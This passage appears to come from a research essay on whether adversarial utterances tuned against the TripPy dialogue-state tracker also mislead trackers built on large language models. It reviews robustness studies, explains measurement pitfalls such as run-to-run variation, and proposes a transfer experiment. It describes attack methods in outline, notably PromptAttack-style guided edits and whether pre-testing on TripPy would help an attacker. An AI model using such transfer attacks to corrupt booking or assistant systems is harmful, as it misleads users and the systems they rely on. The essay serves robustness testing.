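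Here is an invented prompt for the restaurant example, with the output each arrangement should give:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Return the slots that the user sets in the latest turn, as JSON (a text format for structured data). |
| Slot descriptions | restaurant-area: the location of the restaurant; restaurant-food: the type of food; restaurant-book time: the time of the booking |
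| Conversation so far | The user has asked for a restaurant in the centre, and the system has asked what food they want. |
| Latest utterance | "British, please, and a table at 18:00." |
| Output | {"restaurant-food": "british", "restaurant-book time": "18:00"} |
| State after merging | restaurant-area = centre; restaurant-food = British; restaurant-book time = 18:00 |
| Same state as a function call | book_restaurant(area="centre", food="british", time="18:00") |

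The choice of output format affects how long an error lasts. If the tracker returns only new pairs and misses "centre", the area slot stays empty until the user says "centre" again, much as in TripPy. A function call has to include every argument, so the model gets another chance to find "centre" each time it writes a call.

### The missing test and the nearest evidence

No published study appears to have tested whether utterances crafted using TripPy, or another tracker of its generation, mislead a tracker built on a large language model. SEP-Attack's success rates on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B can't substitute for such a test, because those models were classifying news items and reviews.

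The nearest tests use noise, rewording or extra remarks that nobody fitted to a tracker, so they measure fragility, not transfer.

Song and colleagues tested five models on the MultiWOZ 2.1 test set. They instructed GPT-4o to write remarks by a friend of the user that would not change any slot, and inserted one in most turns. The scores are joint goal accuracy for one domain at a time, averaged over five domains, so they are not comparable with TripPy's 61.3%.

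| Model | Original dialogues | Points lost with a second speaker | Share of accuracy lost (calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 3.5 | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 3.3 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.3% | 2.3 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0% | 1.1 | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 1.4 | 3% |

In one case, the user asks about Warkworth House and the friend adds that they are curious about its history. The tracker misses the hotel's name, which it had found without the remark. Changed labels don't seem to explain the losses, because GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on 100 dialogues in which human reviewers found no inconsistent slots.

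The smaller losses could be due to chance, since Song and colleagues used each model's default randomness settings and reported no repeated runs. Their slot-level results are also hard to reconcile with the table. They report that GPT-4o's accuracy on values copied from the user's words fell from 90.6% to 50.0%, but a drop that large should have lowered joint goal accuracy by far more than 3.5 points.

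Carranza and Rojas replaced random words in the user's utterances with random tokens. With 20% of words replaced, their fine-tuned tracker fell from 65.9% to 52.1% on MultiWOZ 2.1, a GPT-2 tracker from 58.1% to 43.5%, and a BERT tracker from 52.7% to 36.8%. They conclude that their tracker is much more robust, but it lost 13.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the GPT-2 tracker and 15.9 for the BERT tracker. The experiment is weak evidence for or against that conclusion, because they don't name the language model or explain how they scored sentences against slot-value labels, and random replacement can destroy the values themselves.

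In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) also tested rewording on function calls. They had a language model reword 200 requests while keeping the values needed for each call. Nine models lost between 8% and 19% of their accuracy. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 91.5% to 84.5%, and Granite 3.1 8B fell from 94.5% to 77.0%.

Most of this loss probably comes from the scoring rather than the models. When "Miami,Florida" became "Miami,FL" in one request, models wrote "Miami, FL" as the location. The scoring list accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", so this answer was marked wrong. Mismatched values made up 70% to 90% of the errors, and the two researchers attribute most failures to the scoring.

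Newer models also have trouble with altered requests. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Making requests indirect, vague, distracting or contradictory lowered average success from 97.9% to 77.3%. About 90% of these failures came from choosing the wrong tool. In a booking system, that could mean searching for a hotel when the user wanted a restaurant, which would make every slot wrong. But vague or contradictory requests are harder for people too, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

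Spoken requests cause further errors. *BFCL Audio* adds noise, accents and stumbles to about 6,200 tasks. According to its summary, even the best system's performance fell by about 10%. Misheard names and numbers were among the worst mistakes, and a tracker can't recover a name that speech recognition got wrong.

### How models lose and keep what the user said

Language models also fail on unaltered conversations. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time. They tested 15 models on six tasks and ran each instruction ten times. Performance fell by an average of 39%.

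On one of the tasks, writing function calls, GPT-4.1 scored 94.7 with the full instruction and 62.9 when the instruction arrived in pieces. It scored 98.5 when it received all the pieces in one message, so the rewording involved in splitting the instruction does not explain the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell further, from 95.4 to 33.3.

Laban and Hayashi found that models often guess missing details early and then rely too much on their own wrong answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the problem is models misjudging what users intend, not a lack of capability. Under both explanations, a tracker that also has to hold the conversation could fail in turn five because of something it said in turn two.

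Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, examined the internals of eight models that write database queries directly from the conversation, without an explicit belief state. They blocked each model from using the text where the user had stated a value. Accuracy on that value fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking other text of the same length had little effect.

When a user changes a value, the old one keeps some of its influence. Dokme and Heck masked the same mention of a value in paired dialogues, one where the value was still current and one where it was outdated. Averaged over the models, masking reduced support for the value by 14.7 units of log-probability when it was current and by 6.3 when it was outdated. A repair such as "from London, no, I meant Cambridge" might therefore be difficult for these models as well as for trackers of TripPy's generation.

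### What changes in the measurement

A language model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next. Suppose a tracker is always right on 60% of turns, always wrong on 20%, and right half the time on the other 20%. It gets 70% of turns right in its first run. In a second run on identical text, it gets some of those turns wrong, amounting to 5% of all turns. The apparent flip rate is therefore 7% (5/70) without any edit.

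Random variation between runs raises the transfer rate when the language model is the target. When it is the source, the denominator includes chance flips, most of which don't recur in the target, so the rate falls. The remedy is to run each version of an utterance several times and count a flip only if the tracker is right in most runs on the original and wrong in most runs on the altered version. Comparing the original runs with a second set on the same unedited utterance shows how many flips still occur by chance.

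Counting a failure in any run as a failure overall would inflate the failure count. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), one model had 84 failures with one paraphrase per question and 182 when failing on any of five paraphrases counted as a failure.

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduces the variation between runs but does not remove it. In Laban and Hayashi's experiments, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs shrank to 2.8 points when instructions were given in one message, but stayed at around 30 when they were spread over several. Most tracking tests use a fixed conversation, so their variation is probably closer to 2.8 points.

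Formatting can also cause false flips. If an odd word makes the model add a comment to its JSON, a strict parser may reject a correct state. This raises the transfer rate if it happens more on altered utterances. If it happens on the originals too, those turns drop out of the denominator, and it is unclear whether the rate rises or falls. Format errors were comparatively rare in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but when Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor gave models extra tools to choose from, wrong syntax accounted for 26% of the resulting failures in GPT-4o-mini and 33% in o1-mini. Testers should use a tolerant parser for every version and report unreadable answers separately rather than discard them, because a booking system can't use an unreadable state.

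Free-text values cause the same upward bias, as the Miami example shows. PromptAttack leaves values in place, so the bias should be smaller than with paraphrases that rewrite names. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest matching values by similarity of meaning. This suits descriptions better than times or places, because a loose match could accept 18:30 for 18:00, hiding a real flip and lowering the rate. For most MultiWOZ slots, it is safer to use a list of accepted spellings and have people check any answer not on it.

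The prompt is part of the tracker being attacked. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor left the requests unchanged and added about three related functions to each function list, accuracy fell by 1% to 8%. But when Zheng and colleagues put clear aliases beside disguised tool names, GPT-5.4-mini's successes rose from 21 to 30 out of 30. A poor prompt will probably raise the transfer rate by making the tracker easier to mislead, and a prompt tuned on the altered utterances will lower it. The tester should write several prompts, use validation dialogues to finalize them and report the result for each.

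Finally, MultiWOZ has been public for years, so its test dialogues and labels could be in a model's training data, even if the tracker is called "zero-shot". Outsiders can rarely check whether they are.

Exposure can bias the rate in either direction. If a model has memorised the answer to the original wording, any rewording may cause a flip. But a lightly edited dialogue may still trigger the memorised answer, making the model appear robust. Unguided edits also disturb the original wording, so comparing them with guided edits should remove much of the first effect. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes rewording whole benchmarks while keeping each question's meaning, which could provide a fresh starting point. New dialogues written after the models' training and kept private would be better still.

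### A test that would settle the question

The experiment could use an existing attack, the minimising version of PromptAttack tuned on TripPy, and a matched control in which BERT fills the same gaps after random vectors instead of tuned ones. Both sets of edits go through the label check before any large language model is tested on them.

1. **Measure the effect of guidance.** Draw one turn from each of 800 test dialogues, so that no two turns share a conversation. Prepare the original utterance, the guided edit and the control edit.
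2. **Measure strict transfer.** From the rest of the test set, collect 150 guided edits and 150 control edits that flipped TripPy, together with their originals.
3. **Vary the tracker.** Use models from four families, each with two differently worded slot prompts and one function-call prompt.
4. **Repeat.** Run every input five times, with the original earlier turns and the same earlier belief state each time.
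5. **Check for exposure.** Repeat the first step on a smaller set of new, private dialogues.

Published success rates against TripPy suggest that there would be enough flips. At those rates, the guided edits would flip TripPy on about 820 of the test set's roughly 7,360 turns, and BERT-M, the nearest published equivalent of the control, would flip it on about 225. If the label check removes too many of the control flips, the tester can draw new random vectors and make more control edits.

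The first two steps need 3,000 inputs. Running each input five times on each of 12 combinations of model and prompt produces 180,000 answers. The cost should be manageable, because Laban and Hayashi simulated more than 200,000 whole conversations for an estimated $5,000, although newer models may cost more per answer.

If a tracker gets 60% of the 800 original turns right, the paired comparison covers 480 turns. If 15% of those flip under only one of the two edits, the margin of error on the difference in flip rates is about 3.5 percentage points. PromptAttack beat BERT-M by 13 to 24 points on the older trackers, so a similar difference would be easy to detect.

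If guided edits flip a language-model tracker clearly more often than control edits do, across several prompts and model families, then tuning on TripPy produces utterances that also work on these trackers. If both kinds of edit flip it equally often, and more often than repeated runs on the original do, the tracker is sensitive to odd wording and tuning on TripPy gives the attacker no advantage. If neither kind flips it more often than repeated runs do, the test provides no evidence that utterances tuned on TripPy work on these trackers.

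The second step shows whether guided edits that flipped TripPy's predictions mislead the language model more often than guided edits in general. If they do, trying guided edits on TripPy first would help an attacker.
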